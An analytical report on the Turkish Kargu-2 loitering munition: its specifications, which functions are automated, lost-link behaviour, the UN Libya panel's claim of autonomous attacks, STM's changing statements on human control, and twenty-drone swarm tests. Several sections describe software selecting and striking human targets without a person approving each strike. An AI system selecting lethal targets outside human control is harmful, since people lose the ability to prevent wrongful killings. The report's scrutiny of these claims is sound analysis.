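# The STM Kargu-2 loitering munition: design, autonomy and the maker's statements on human control

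## What the Kargu-2 is and which of its functions are automated

The Kargu is a small, four-rotor armed drone that the Turkish company STM makes for ground troops. One soldier can carry and operate it. It flies to an area up to ten kilometres away, sends back video, and attacks by diving at a target and exploding. The Turkish Armed Forces have had it since 2018. It drew wide attention in 2021, when a UN panel of experts named the Kargu-2 as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon system used in Libya. The term means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a legal definition.

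The Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), which orders the Kargu for Turkish forces, is also the majority shareholder of STM, the company that makes it. A government committee founded STM by decree in 1991 to supply engineering and project management to the armed forces and the procurement agency that is now the SSB, according to the company text in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018). In a June 2024 brochure, STM said it had 850 employees and listed warships, submarine modernisation and NATO intelligence software among its other work.

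"Kargu" means both a mountainside observation tower and a sparrowhawk in Old Turkish, according to STM's *Loitering Munition KARGU Carrying Armour-Piercing Warhead Hits Target with Pinpoint Accuracy* (2024). Sources use the name "Kargu-2" inconsistently, but it is safest to read it as the version that reached Turkish forces from January 2020, and "Kargu" as the whole line. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) used both "Kargu 2" and "Kargu" for the drone that STM was showing for the first time. Daily Sabah's *Domestic kamikaze mini drones delivered to Turkish security forces* (2020) described the Kargu-2 as an update of the 2018 model, with a contract for 356. C4Defence's *Loitering Munition to Turkish Armed Forces* (2020) credited the update with a higher "autonomy level" but did not say which functions had changed. Another C4Defence delivery notice, from April 2020, mentioned an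 improved target detection algorithm. STM's English brochures from 2021 onward use only "KARGU". The KarguFPV is a separate, much lighter drone, which TurDef's *STM Tests Its New Kargu FPV Kamikaze UAV with Warhead* calls "a radically different design".

### Specifications

The drone has grown heavier since its launch and can stay in the air three times as long. The November 2020 figures below come from sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), which reproduces STM's text, and the current figures come from STM's product page, *KARGU*.

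| | Army Recognition, 2017 | sUAS News, November 2020 | STM, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 6.2 kg | 7.06 kg | 7.7 kg |
| Range | 5 km | 5 km | 10 km with external antenna, 6.5 km without |
| Endurance | 10 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Speed | 72 km/h maximum | 72 km/h maximum | 20 m/s (72 km/h) cruise |
| Maximum altitude | 1,000 m | 2,800 m above sea level | 3,000 m above sea level |
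| Optical zoom | 30x | 10x | 10x |

The product page also gives a dive speed of "~150 km/s", which is an error. STM's 2026 brochure, also titled *KARGU*, gives 150 km/h.

The Kargu-2's published range is roughly the distance at which an operator can still receive video from the drone and send it commands. The radio connection that carries both, called the data link, reaches 10 km or 6.5 km depending on the antenna. The drone itself could fly 36 km in half an hour at cruise speed.

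The Kargu-2 can carry an anti-personnel or an armour-piercing warhead, and soldiers can swap the two in the field. The anti-personnel warhead weighs 1.4 kg, throws 840 metal fragments and has a proximity fuze that sets it off near the target. The armour-piercing warhead weighs 1.1 kg, has an impact fuze and, according to STM, can penetrate 300 mm of armour steel. In May 2026 STM added a pod that jams radars (STM, 2026).

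### Four functions behind one word

A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of how much control people keep over such weapons, adds that the drone can use sensor-based analysis to find targets. Models vary greatly in how much of the finding and striking they automate, which the word "autonomous" does not show.

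On the Kargu, "autonomy" can refer to four functions. *Autonomous navigation* is flying a route and holding position without manual steering. *Target recognition* is software labelling objects in the camera image, for example as a vehicle or a person. *Target selection* is deciding which object to attack. *Terminal guidance* is steering the final dive onto a target already selected. Software can handle navigation, recognition and terminal guidance while a person selects the target. The drone becomes a lethal autonomous weapon system when software also selects the target and the attack follows with no further human action.

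A weapon has a "man in the loop" if it strikes only when a person orders that particular strike. It has a "man on the loop" if it can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the strike goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having a human in the loop. Bode and Watts contrast these with the Harpy, an Israeli munition for attacking air defences that many analysts class as an autonomous weapon. But they argue that an operator's control over a particular decision may be "more nominal than meaningful" when the operator approves targets that the system has designated. Among the 24 munitions in their catalogue, they found references to AI only for the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

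### One sortie, step by step

The operator plans the mission on a ten-inch tablet with a joystick attached. The drone is ready in under a minute, takes off vertically and flies the planned route by itself. STM calls this "fully autonomous navigation", a term that doesn't indicate who chooses the target. At 20 m/s, the drone covers 10 km in 8 minutes 20 seconds.

The return flight takes just as long, which leaves 13 minutes 20 seconds of the half hour for searching. If the operator doesn't plan to bring the drone back, there are 21 minutes 40 seconds. STM rates the Kargu for winds of 10 m/s. If its cruise speed is an airspeed, a headwind of that strength doubles the outward flight to 16 minutes 40 seconds and leaves less than eight minutes for searching, even with the same wind behind the drone on the way back. On its published figures, the 2017 model would have spent 500 of its 600 seconds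 flying 5 km out and back, leaving 100 seconds to search.

During the search, the operator watches video from a daylight camera with 10x zoom or from a thermal camera. STM lists the daylight camera's resolution as 720p and the thermal camera's as 640 by 400 pixels. It does not say whether software points the camera or selects where a single Kargu searches. It mentions coordinated scanning of an area only for the swarm, a later development in which several drones share information and divide up a task.

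The drone runs its target recognition software on board. The 2018 text that MilitaryLeak reprinted lists "embedded and real-time object tracking, detection and classification" and gives "vehicle, person etc." as examples of targets. The current product page still lists a target recognition system. The example categories are broad, since "person" covers both soldiers and farmers. STM publishes neither error rates nor a list of what the software can tell apart. It also does not say what happens after the software labels an object, such as whether a box appears on the operator's screen or the drone starts to follow the object without a command.

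According to STM, the operator selects the target. On its product page, STM describes the strike as "fully performed by the operator" and based on the man-in-the-loop principle. In its 2024 release, STM refers to targets "spotted by the operator" and says the user may choose to strike after detecting and confirming the target's location. *Vurucu İHA Teknolojilerinde Küresel Eğilimler*, a paper from the company's think tank, STM ThinkTech, describes the same division of labour.

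STM does not spell out the steps an operator takes to use the Kargu, although it does for its other drones. With the Boyga, which drops mortar bombs, the user either picks an object in the camera video and leaves the rest to the tracker, or enters a coordinate. *IDEF 2025* (Valpolini, 2025) gives the whole sequence for the Alpagut, a larger munition: the operator locks the weapon on a target, it lines itself up and waits, and it dives only after a final human confirmation. The Kargu may well work in one of these ways. Daily Sabah reported in 2020 that it had target modes based on coordinates and on images. An operator who marks an object on a screen has chosen that object, but one who enters a coordinate has chosen only a place, and whoever is standing there when the drone arrives becomes the target.

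A vertical dive from 500 m, the mission altitude in the 2020 specifications, takes 12 seconds at 150 km/h. A 45-degree dive takes 17 seconds, and both would take longer in practice because the drone needs time to reach that speed. It is unclear whether the operator or software steers during the dive. The 2018 text included the phrase "Joint autonomous tracking, steering & hit", which suggests that software flies the drone into a target it is tracking. The current list includes "optical guidance and target tracking", which fits the same reading. But the product page also describes the operator steering the drone towards a target by camera, at least when it carries a radio-seeking payload, and "fully performed by the operator" could mean that the operator steers manually throughout the dive. Most likely, a person picks the target and orders the strike, and software keeps the drone on it, but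 STM has not said so explicitly.

The operator can call off the strike until some point in those 12 seconds, but STM does not say how late an abort still works. After an abort, the Kargu can make its fuze safe, fly home and land for reuse, or it can destroy itself in the air. A drone falling at 150 km/h needs room to pull out (nearly 90 m if it can brake at one g), so an abort in the last two seconds would probably come too late.

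### When the link fails

Radio jamming is routine in war, and a lost link is where the four functions come apart.

Suppose the operator has marked a lorry and ordered the strike, and the link then fails. The camera, tracker and flight computer are all on board, so in principle the drone can finish the dive alone. Most people would still call this a man-in-the-loop strike, because a person selected the target and software supplied only terminal guidance. But the operator can no longer abort. If the link drops during the dive, the operator loses a few seconds in which to do so. If it drops minutes earlier, while the drone is following a moving lorry, the lorry may have stopped beside a school bus by the time the drone dives, and nobody can intervene. The tracker may also switch to the wrong vehicle, for example when the lorry passes under a bridge and a different one comes out. If the software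 carries on with that vehicle, it has in effect made a new selection, though nobody designed it to.

If the drone loses contact with its operator while it is still searching and nobody has marked a target, it may fly home, circle or land, in which case only its navigation is autonomous. If it instead attacks something that its recognition software has labelled as a target, software has made the selection, and the drone meets the usual description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. An attack on a coordinate that the operator entered before contact was lost is an intermediate case, because a person chose the place, as an artillery officer does, but nobody looked at it before the explosion.

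STM does not say in its brochures or on its product page what a single Kargu does in any of these situations. It lists return-to-home as a function but does not say whether a lost link triggers it.

### KERKES: missions without satellites or radio

STM has developed KERKES, navigation software for drones that have lost satellite positioning. It uses landmarks to compare a map stored in the drone's memory with the view from a dedicated downward-looking camera, and combines the result with readings from motion sensors. According to STM's *GNSS-Independent Navigation*, an up-to-date aerial photo map gives the drone its actual coordinates. Without a map, the drone can only work out its speed and its position relative to the take-off point.

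STM has claimed that KERKES does more than navigate autonomously. In its August 2021 brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, STM wrote that drones with KERKES can also carry out missions "when RF [radio] communication is not possible". When STM (2022) announced that the project was complete, its general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, said that without communication the system estimates its location from sensor images, "allowing strikes against targets detected by artificial intelligence and deep learning techniques".

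Taken literally, that sentence describes a drone that loses its link before anyone has marked a target and attacks anyway. It could also mean something milder, since "communication" might refer to satellite signals, and a person might have approved the target earlier. But if the drone strikes something its software has detected while it has no radio contact, an operator has no chance to order that particular strike. The 2021 brochure contains the man-in-the-loop promise for the Kargu and, a few pages later, mentions radio-silent missions for STM's drones in general, but it doesn't reconcile the two.

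Whether this bears on the Kargu depends on when it got KERKES, and STM's statements about that conflict. SSB and STM signed the development contract on 23 August 2019. In September 2021 STM ThinkTech quoted the head of SSB, who still used the future tense, saying the system will estimate its position and the target will be hit. KERKES passed acceptance in 2022. STM's September 2024 release described the Kargu as "integrated with technologies" that let it operate without GPS through KERKES, and STM's *Second Export Success of KARGU with Armour-Piercing Warhead* (2025) repeated the sentence in June 2025. One month later, in STM's *GNSS-Independent Operation Capability for UAV's* (2025), Güleryüz said the company had put KERKES into the Togan, an unarmed surveillance drone, and was "now extending it to our strike UAVs".

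The July 2025 statement deserves more weight because it specifies which drone has the system, and a company has little reason to play down its own product. It also fits the economics, since STM concedes on its KERKES page that such equipment often makes a loitering munition too expensive to throw away. STM says it is working on having a better-equipped reconnaissance drone guide the munitions instead. By January 2026, after a live test with twenty Kargus, STM was listing KERKES among the capabilities of its swarm drones (STM, 2026). The Kargu probably received KERKES in the second half of 2025 at the earliest.

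### The RF seeker

An RF seeker detects radio transmitters so that a drone can home in on them. STM's version is passive, meaning it receives signals without sending any. It can guide the drone to an enemy transmitter or jammer, or along a friendly beam back to base. The technical table that STM printed in August 2021, and repeated in 2024, lists "Automatic Target Selection" and "User-Assisted Target Selection In The Air", each followed by "Yes".

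STM does not define either phrase. Automatic selection might only mean that the receiver picks one signal out of several and points towards it, leaving the attack to the operator. It might also mean that the drone attacks the signal it has picked, as the Harpy does with radars. The later documents fit the first meaning better. In the 2026 brochure, STM writes that the Kargu detects transmitters autonomously and neutralises them "under man-in-the-loop control". STM (2025) reports a field test in which the drone located the pilot of a small attack drone by his radio signals. Güleryüz called the system "fully autonomous" but then said that the final dive took place "under operator control". On this account, detection and homing are automatic, but the operator decides whether to strike. The test also shows that the seeker can be used against people as well as machines, since the pilot was holding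 the transmitter it located.

As with KERKES, STM advertised the seeker well before the hardware was ready. In August 2021 it wrote that the seeker "works integrated with" the Kargu. In an undated article that a user reposted on a defence forum, *STM develops 'Anti-Radiation KARGU UAV'*, an STM manager, Erhan Öztürk, spoke of prototypes and of fielding in 2022. But in September 2024 the company said that it had entered the final phase of integration, and it announced success on 24 July 2025. The current product page describes the seeker as integrated in one paragraph and its development as "ongoing" in another.

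### What the drone had in 2020

In 2020, KERKES was still in the first or second year of its development contract, and the Kargu-2's RF seeker was a prototype at most. This counts against any account of Libya in which the drone navigated by camera after losing GPS or homed in on a radio by itself. An unannounced trial is possible, but STM's documents contain no evidence of one.

It does not settle whether the drone could select a target. A Kargu doesn't need KERKES to reach an area and circle there when satellite navigation is working, and the November 2020 specifications already listed on-board detection and classification, the tracking of moving targets, an "autonomous and precise hit", and both autonomous and manual modes. To combine these functions into an autonomous attack, a programmer would only need to add a rule that makes the drone dive when the software labels something as a target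 with enough confidence. The rule would not change any figure in a specifications table. An outsider would need the code, or a test flight with the link cut, to find out whether the 2020 drone had this rule, and STM's published material includes neither.

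## What STM and Turkish officials have said about human control

STM advertised the Kargu's strike as autonomous until at least November 2020, but by August 2021 it was saying that the operator carried out the strike. Between those dates, a UN panel published two paragraphs on the drone's use in Libya, and newspapers around the world reported that a drone might have hunted people on its own.

### The marketing up to 2020

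In the 2018 text that MilitaryLeak reprinted, STM promised an "autonomous and precise hit with minimal collateral damage". It wrote that the drone could use image processing and machine learning to respond to fixed or moving targets ("vehicle, person etc."), and that one soldier could operate it in "both autonomous and manual modes". STM mentioned an in-flight abort, but did not mention anyone approving a target or use the phrase "man in the loop".

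An "autonomous hit" can mean that software steers the drone into a lorry somebody has already marked, though a buyer could easily have taken the phrase as an offer of a drone that finds and kills by itself. Turkish Minute, summarising a Forbes article in June 2020, described roughly the first kind of attack. It wrote that in "standard mode" an operator up to six miles away controls the drone directly, and the drone locks on to a target and dives. The summary also said that the Kargu-2 locates, tracks and identifies targets "without human assistance". "Standard mode" suggests that there was another mode, but Turkish Minute did not describe an attack in one.

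### The facial recognition claim

Murat İkinci, who ran STM at the time, is the source of the often-repeated claim that the Kargu can recognise faces. Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army’s inventory as of 2020* (2019) took the claim from the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet, as Forbes did nine months later, so it dates from 12 September 2019 or earlier. İkinci was talking about a batch of 30 upgraded drones due the following year.

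Daily Sabah quoted several of İkinci's remarks directly but only paraphrased this one, reporting that all the drones had "artificial intelligence (AI) and facial recognition systems". Other figures in the article give reason to doubt its accuracy. It reported that İkinci gave the drone's weight as "less than 70 kilograms", when it weighs about 7 kg, and its range as 15 km, when STM was still publishing 5 km a year later. It also reported that the 30 drones could destroy a brigade and a warship, though 30 of the Kargu's anti-personnel warheads weigh only 42 kg in total.

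STM did not list facial recognition in its 2018 text or its 2021 and 2024 brochures. STM's *AA Tours State of the Art Turkish UAV Maker* (2020), published the same month as the Forbes article, mentions only "advanced machine vision capabilities".

The camera is another reason for doubt. If the 720p camera with 10x zoom has a 60-degree field of view at its widest, then at full zoom from 500 m it would show a strip of ground about 58 m wide, and a face would be about three pixels across. Software usually needs several dozen pixels to tell one person from another. At 50 m the face would be about 33 pixels across, but a drone diving at 150 km/h would then be just over a second from impact.

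İkinci or the reporter probably meant software that distinguishes people from vehicles, which STM did advertise. Turkish Minute wrote that the feature suggested the drone "can seek out specific individuals", but this seems to be a journalist's inference rather than something İkinci said.

### What the UN panel wrote

The passage about Libya comes from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (S/2021/229, 8 March 2021). The Panel was monitoring sanctions and mentioned the Kargu-2 while explaining how foreign weapons had changed the course of the war.

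Paragraph 63 first describes the offensive that Faiez Serraj, prime minister of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli, announced on 27 March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had been attacking the city for a year. It then describes the Turkish frigates, air defence guns and artillery that helped Serraj's side break out. The Panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

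In paragraph 64 the Panel added that the retreating units faced "continual harassment" from combat aircraft and autonomous weapons. It said the two were highly effective in combination against the Pantsir S-1 air defence systems on Haftar's side. It mentioned "significant casualties" but did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2.

The wording of paragraph 63 uses "or", so remotely piloted aircraft could have carried out any particular attack. In paragraph 64 the Panel used "and", which asserts that autonomous weapons took part, but it was describing a group of weapons and named the Kargu-2 only as an example. The Panel's table of illegal arms transfers to Serraj's side also lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, an Israeli munition that many analysts do class as autonomous. The Panel's claim about "systems" could therefore be true of the Harpy but not of the Kargu-2.

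The Panel also did not date any Kargu-2 strike. Many news stories give the date as March 2020, which is the month of Serraj's announcement. The Panel's table lists 27 May 2020 as the date it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya. The drones may have arrived earlier, and Serraj's forces did not finish pushing Haftar's away from Tripoli until early June, so the Kargu-2 could have taken part in the pursuit.

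The published evidence for the passage is thin. A footnote to the heading of the whole section lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank publications, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own, although a sentence about jamming a few lines after the Kargu-2 passage has one citing a confidential source.

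The Panel also cites annex 30, a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2. It explains elsewhere that such infographics give the details and evidence of the main embargo violations, so the annex relates to the finding that Turkey supplied the drone, not to how anyone used it.

"Programmed to attack" without a data link describes what a weapon can do, and could also apply to a drone that finishes its dive on a marked lorry after jamming has cut the link. The word "find" extends the Panel's claim to a drone that looks for its own target after launch. The Panel did not explain how it knew that the Kargu-2 could do this, or say whether anyone had used it that way.

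### How outsiders read the evidence

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, and the journalist David Hambling were the first to report on the passage. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) summarised Kallenborn's May 2021 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a warning of a possible first, and noted that the UN experts had not explicitly determined whether the drone killed anyone. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) made the same point and added "if confirmed". Other outlets were less careful. A Business Insider headline that circulated on 1 June described a "rogue" drone that attacked a person "without being instructed to", although the Panel had written "programmed", which implies that somebody instructed it.

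Kallenborn has also pointed out that a drone under manual control and one attacking autonomously look the same from outside. Wreckage can identify the model and video can show the impact, but neither shows whether somebody a few kilometres away chose the target on a tablet. Unless the drone's memory survives, the people who set up the mission have the best evidence.

The French defence site Theatrum Belli gave a more specific reason for doubt in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. It argued that the Panel worked mostly at a distance, because of the war and the pandemic, and relied on testimony and social media. It is hard to see how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic could assert that they were flying with complete autonomy, particularly as soldiers do not normally use them this way. The Panel did travel to Libya, but only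 in late November 2020, months after the retreat.

This objection is good but not decisive. One of the Panel's confidential military sources could have programmed the drones, and that person's account would be stronger evidence than an intercept. Radio silence during an attack would be consistent with the operator having marked the target earlier, and a working video link would not prove that anyone had used it to choose a target. But the Panel gave no sign that any of its sources had programmed the drones, and readers cannot check whether one had.

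*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is more concerned with definitions. It opens by announcing the age of autonomous warfare, then immediately adds, "Or so it would seem." It argues that the definitional questions won't get any easier and should be settled now. However, it describes the strike more definitely than the Panel did. It says Serraj's side used Kargu-2 drones to strike a retreating column, whereas the Panel had written "or" and "such as".

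Whether the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020 was an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. It may well have been one if the term covers any munition that can complete an attack without a data link. A stricter definition would also require the software to select the target, which the Panel asserts in its two paragraphs but does not support.

### The denials

Özgür Güleryüz had succeeded İkinci by the time STM answered. The EurAsian Times quotes his remarks from a 2021 Nikkei Asia report. He said an attack requires "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel it at any time before the drone strikes. According to him, STM used autonomy only for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. He said that autonomous technology was developing quickly, "but we are not there yet". He added that STM believed, on ethical grounds, that a human should be in the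 loop.

This is the clearest statement anyone at STM made about the Kargu in response to the Panel, but it does not cover what the drone does without a data link, and the Panel had described attacks that need none. Without a link, an operator can neither order a strike on a target seen in the video nor cancel one. Pressing a button also does not by itself show that a person chose the target. The button could order a strike on one particular lorry, which would put a man in the loop, or it could start a mission in which the drone attacks whatever it recognises in an area.

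Güleryüz's statement that "we are not there yet" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his answer. Software that can tell a human from an animal and from a vehicle already does the difficult part of an autonomous attack, even if it does it badly. He may have meant that the software was not reliable enough to trust with the decision, which would be sensible but is different from saying that the drone cannot attempt an autonomous attack.

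The trade press mixed these claims together. The headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* is about what the drone can do, but the article opens with STM's denial that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, which is about how someone used it.

İsmail Demir, then head of the SSB, gave the state's response in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He says that an autonomous attack was impossible because the Turkish Armed Forces have a mechanism for issuing the final order that is "far from any ambiguity". He also says, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field", but adds that Turkish forces never engage a target that is not "100% determined" and that even navigation to the target takes place under human control.

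Güleryüz said the technology was not ready yet, while Demir said Turkey could field it. Demir may have been speaking of Turkish industry in general and Güleryüz of STM's product. But if both statements are true, the safeguard was the chain of orders and not a technical limit. Demir's remark about navigation also conflicts with the "fully autonomous navigation" that STM advertised.

The chain of orders Demir described is part of the Turkish Armed Forces' rules, while the Panel was writing about an offensive by Serraj's forces, with Turkish advisers in support. The Panel did not say who operated the Kargu-2s. Demir's answer is relevant if Turkish soldiers did, though outsiders cannot verify it. It does not cover use by Libyan fighters.

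Both answers are consistent with a drone that could select targets but had never been used that way, and with one that had no such function. The public account had also become muddled. TurDef's *Western Media Targets STM’s Kargu-2* repeats that the Kargu uses machine learning "to select and engage targets, according to STM", but a few paragraphs later it defends the drone on the ground that it "does not decide about the target" because a human at the ground control unit does.

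### How the brochures changed

According to their file names, one of STM's English brochures dates from 13 August 2021 and the next from 27 June 2024. The table compares their wording with the 2018 text and the product page as of June 2026.

| | Strike | Navigation | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilitaryLeak, 2018 | "Autonomous and precise hit" | "autonomous dispatch and operation algorithms" | "object tracking, detection and classification" |
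| STM, August 2021 | "fully performed by the operator", man-in-the-loop | "fully autonomous navigation" | "Automatic Target Recognition System" |
| STM, June 2024 | "performed as Man-in-the-Loop principle" | mission "planned in STM's ground control station software" | "Automatic Target Recognition System" |
| STM, product page, June 2026 | "fully performed by the operator", man-in-the-loop | "fully autonomous navigation" | "Target Recognition System" |

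The big change came in 2021, when STM's brochure no longer mentioned the autonomous hit, the choice between autonomous and manual modes, or machine learning. It still listed target recognition, and it offered KERKES missions without radio contact.

One explanation is that STM was correcting a misleading text. The "autonomous hit" may always have meant terminal guidance, and the company spelled out the operator's role once it saw how others understood the phrase. Turkish Minute's description of the standard mode supports this, because it already had an operator in control nine months before the UN report. Güleryüz's denial also supports it, because he described how the drone worked and did not announce that STM had changed it.

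Alternatively, STM may have changed the drone, for instance by removing an autonomous attack mode. The only evidence for this is the missing words, and STM, which advertises its upgrades early and often, announced no such change.

The third possibility is that STM changed only its language. The timing is consistent with this, since the new wording appeared about five months after the UN report, although STM had also changed its chief executive since June 2020. The August 2021 brochure used the same sentence about the operator for the Alpagu, a small fixed-wing munition, which suggests it was standard company wording rather than a description of one drone's controls. The Alpagu's list of features still included real-time "detection and classification", which no longer appeared in the Kargu's.

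The best explanation of the evidence is that STM both corrected the record and changed its language. STM probably had an operator ordering strikes all along, and it probably began to stress this because the word "autonomous" had become a liability. This doesn't rule out a further mode that STM stopped advertising.

STM's later edits do not clearly show that it loosened its promise of human control. In June 2024 it removed the phrase "fully performed by the operator" from the Kargu's pages, but it kept the man-in-the-loop statement and removed the word "autonomous" altogether, even for navigation. For the Alpagu, it cut the man-in-the-loop sentence and wrote that the drone "can operate autonomously or with remote control". If STM was following a policy on human control when it edited these pages, it did not apply that policy to both drones.

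The product page again includes the full promise, but the paragraphs around it repeat the 2021 brochure, including its misprints ("capabilies", and "vis" for "via"). STM evidently reused old text, so the promise is poor evidence of what the company decided about human control in 2026.

STM still uses its older vocabulary when it announces something new, as Güleryüz did for the RF seeker in the 2025 STM release. According to STM, in 2026 he celebrated the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by twenty Kargus at a military exercise. However, STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits* had described an earlier test in which the swarm attacked "upon a single operator command".

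## Swarm attacks: one operator and twenty drones

STM's swarm software lets one person launch twenty Kargus, which fly to an area, look for targets and split up to attack them. In its August 2021 brochure, STM called the software BUMİN and said that development was continuing. The name honours Bumin Qaghan, who founded the Göktürk Empire, and STM says the old Turkic word means "Division" or "Union".

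### How the drones divide the work

Some swarms have a leader, a drone or ground station that assigns tasks to the others. If the enemy destroys it, the swarm stops working. Under distributed control there is no leader, and each drone makes its own decisions using shared information. The 2021 brochure listed "Central/Distributed" communication, which may mean STM had not yet chosen between them. STM says in *Swarm Technologies*, an undated explainer, that it built the Kargu swarm without a central controller so that no single loss could disable it.

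The drones fly to the area in a formation such as a line, a V or a half-circle, while collision-avoidance software keeps them apart. They then scan the ground, each running object detection on its own camera image. When one drone detects a possible target, the software shares the detection with the rest of the swarm and shows the target to the operator. According to STM, the operator therefore doesn't have to watch every drone's video.

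Next, the software ranks the targets and assigns drones to them, matching anti-personnel warheads to people and armour-piercing warheads to vehicles. The swarm can split into smaller groups, using either fixed rules or AI, and reunite later. Drones can also join or leave mid-mission.

STM doesn't explain how drones without a leader decide which of them attacks which target. A common method in robotics is an auction. Suppose two Kargus could attack the same lorry, one from 200 m away and the other from 600 m. Each broadcasts its distance as a bid, the nearer drone wins, and the other bids for another target. If someone shoots down the winner, the remaining drone takes the lorry. STM says a swarm can tolerate losses only "up to a certain limit", but gives no number. Jamming the radio link between the drones might do more harm than shooting a few of them down, because the drones need the link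 to share targets and tasks.

Under distributed control, the drones coordinate without a leader, but they can still circle until a person orders them to strike. Because they don't need a ground station to coordinate, they could in principle also finish an attack after losing contact with their operator. STM promises that the mission will continue if some drones are lost, but does not say what happens if the swarm loses contact with the operator.

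### From formation flights to live warheads

In January 2026, after years of development, STM announced its first live attack by twenty Kargus. A 2019 video had shown Kargus flying in formation, which requires navigation but no choice of target. In June 2020, The War Zone's *Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export* reported that Kargus could fly manually or semi-autonomously, and that work was under way to let up to twenty attack together. An Airforce Technology profile that also mentions the UN report on Libya said full swarming was 12 to 18 months away.

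The table shows what STM has reported about each demonstration since 2023.

| | Drones | Targets | Ammunition | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haydar Aliyev exercise, Kars, 2023 | 6 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Video released 24 July 2025 | 6 | Mock vehicle and group of personnel | Both warhead types, probably not live | None mentioned |
| Ateş Serbest, Polatlı, October 2025 | 12 | Type not stated | Not stated, probably not live | Ordered take-off |
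| Test at Polatlı, January 2026 | 20 | Three, type not stated | Live anti-personnel | Gave one command for the attack |
| EFES, near İzmir, 20 May 2026 | 20 | Type not stated | Live anti-personnel | "Control" of the swarm, no attack command mentioned |
| Ateş Serbest, Polatlı, October 2026 | 20 | Mock foot soldiers | Live anti-personnel | "Control" of the swarm, no attack command mentioned |

STM (2025) released the swarm attack video during an arms fair in Istanbul but did not say when the attack was filmed. The six drones detect the vehicle and the personnel, and the swarm "automatically splits" into two groups of three, one for each target. STM's release does not mention an operator. For the twelve-drone attack that October, STM (2025) reported that an operator commanded the drones to take off, but did not report a command to attack. Neither attack probably used live warheads, because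 STM later said that the January 2026 test was its first swarm test with live detonations.

STM gave its clearest account of the operator's role after that January test. According to STM's *Swarm UAVs Score Direct Hits in Live Ammunition Test* (2026), the drones flew to the mission area, divided themselves among three targets and attacked "upon a single operator command". The single command also appears in the Turkish version, STM's *Türkiye'de Bir İlk* (2026), so it is not a translator's addition. STM named the head of the SSB and two Turkish generals as observers.

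At EFES, a military exercise with personnel from 50 countries, the swarm attacked during the night phase. STM (2026) wrote that the swarm took off "under the control of a single operator" and detected and classified targets autonomously. STM did not say who designated the targets or whether anyone ordered the final attack.

*STM’nin sürü İHA'ları Ateş Serbest-2026'ya damga vurdu* (Kartal, 2026), a report for the state news agency Anadolu based on a company statement, gives more detail about the timing of the attack in the October 2026 exercise. In the scenario, the swarm took off only after someone had detected enemy foot soldiers. On arrival, the drones detected and classified targets themselves, split into two groups of ten and attacked simultaneously. The operator therefore probably knew roughly what the swarm would find, but Kartal does not say whether anyone checked the targets again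 before the strike.

STM's claims to be first also grew during 2026. In January it called the test a first for Turkey and said that a limited number of countries had such a capability. By 18 May, STM (2026) was calling the same test a world first. But Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports that one Auterion operator used three drones to destroy three targets in a live strike in Florida on 13 January. STM's swarm was much larger, but the company did not give the exact date of its test.

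### What the operator approves

After EFES, Güleryüz celebrated "the fully autonomous destruction of targets by our swarm". STM's *Dünya Savunma Tarihinde Bir İlk!* (2026) uses the equivalent Turkish phrase, "tam otonom şekilde", so the English is not a mistranslation. On its product page, STM still promises man-in-the-loop control, with the strike "fully performed by the operator". The same page also describes a swarm that recognises objects, ranks targets and shares out tasks, but does not mention anyone approving them. STM's May 2026 brochure omits the general sentence about the operator and mentions man-in-the-loop control only for the RF seeker.

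The two statements are compatible if the operator approves every target before the swarm attacks. STM gives this some support by writing in its explainer that the software presents possible targets to the user. In January there were only three targets, few enough for one person to check. But software can show a target to an operator without requiring approval, and STM never describes an operator accepting or rejecting one of the swarm's targets. The account of a single Kargu at the Winter-2023 exercise is clearer. TurDef reported that the operation centre found the target and "the man in the loop" ordered the attack.

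Alternatively, the operator may approve the mission and the area once, and the software may choose the targets within that area. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, described a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person. The single command in January and the sequence in October 2026 both fit this reading. STM also says that drones in the swarm can tell personnel from vehicles and "engage accordingly". In October 2025 it said, more mildly, that the system could automatically direct a drone with the right warhead to a target. If the operator approves only the area, the swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon system in the usual sense, because software selects the targets.

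There is less evidence for man-on-the-loop control, in which the operator only supervises and the swarm attacks unless someone stops it. TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* uses the word "supervision", but only for the flight to the mission area. The EFES release does not mention an attack command, which fits man-on-the-loop control better but is weak evidence. In May, STM wrote that the swarm in the January test had "autonomously engaged" its targets, leaving out the operator's command that it had reported at the time of the test. STM is evidently willing to call an attack autonomous when a person ordered it, as Güleryüz had done with the RF seeker.

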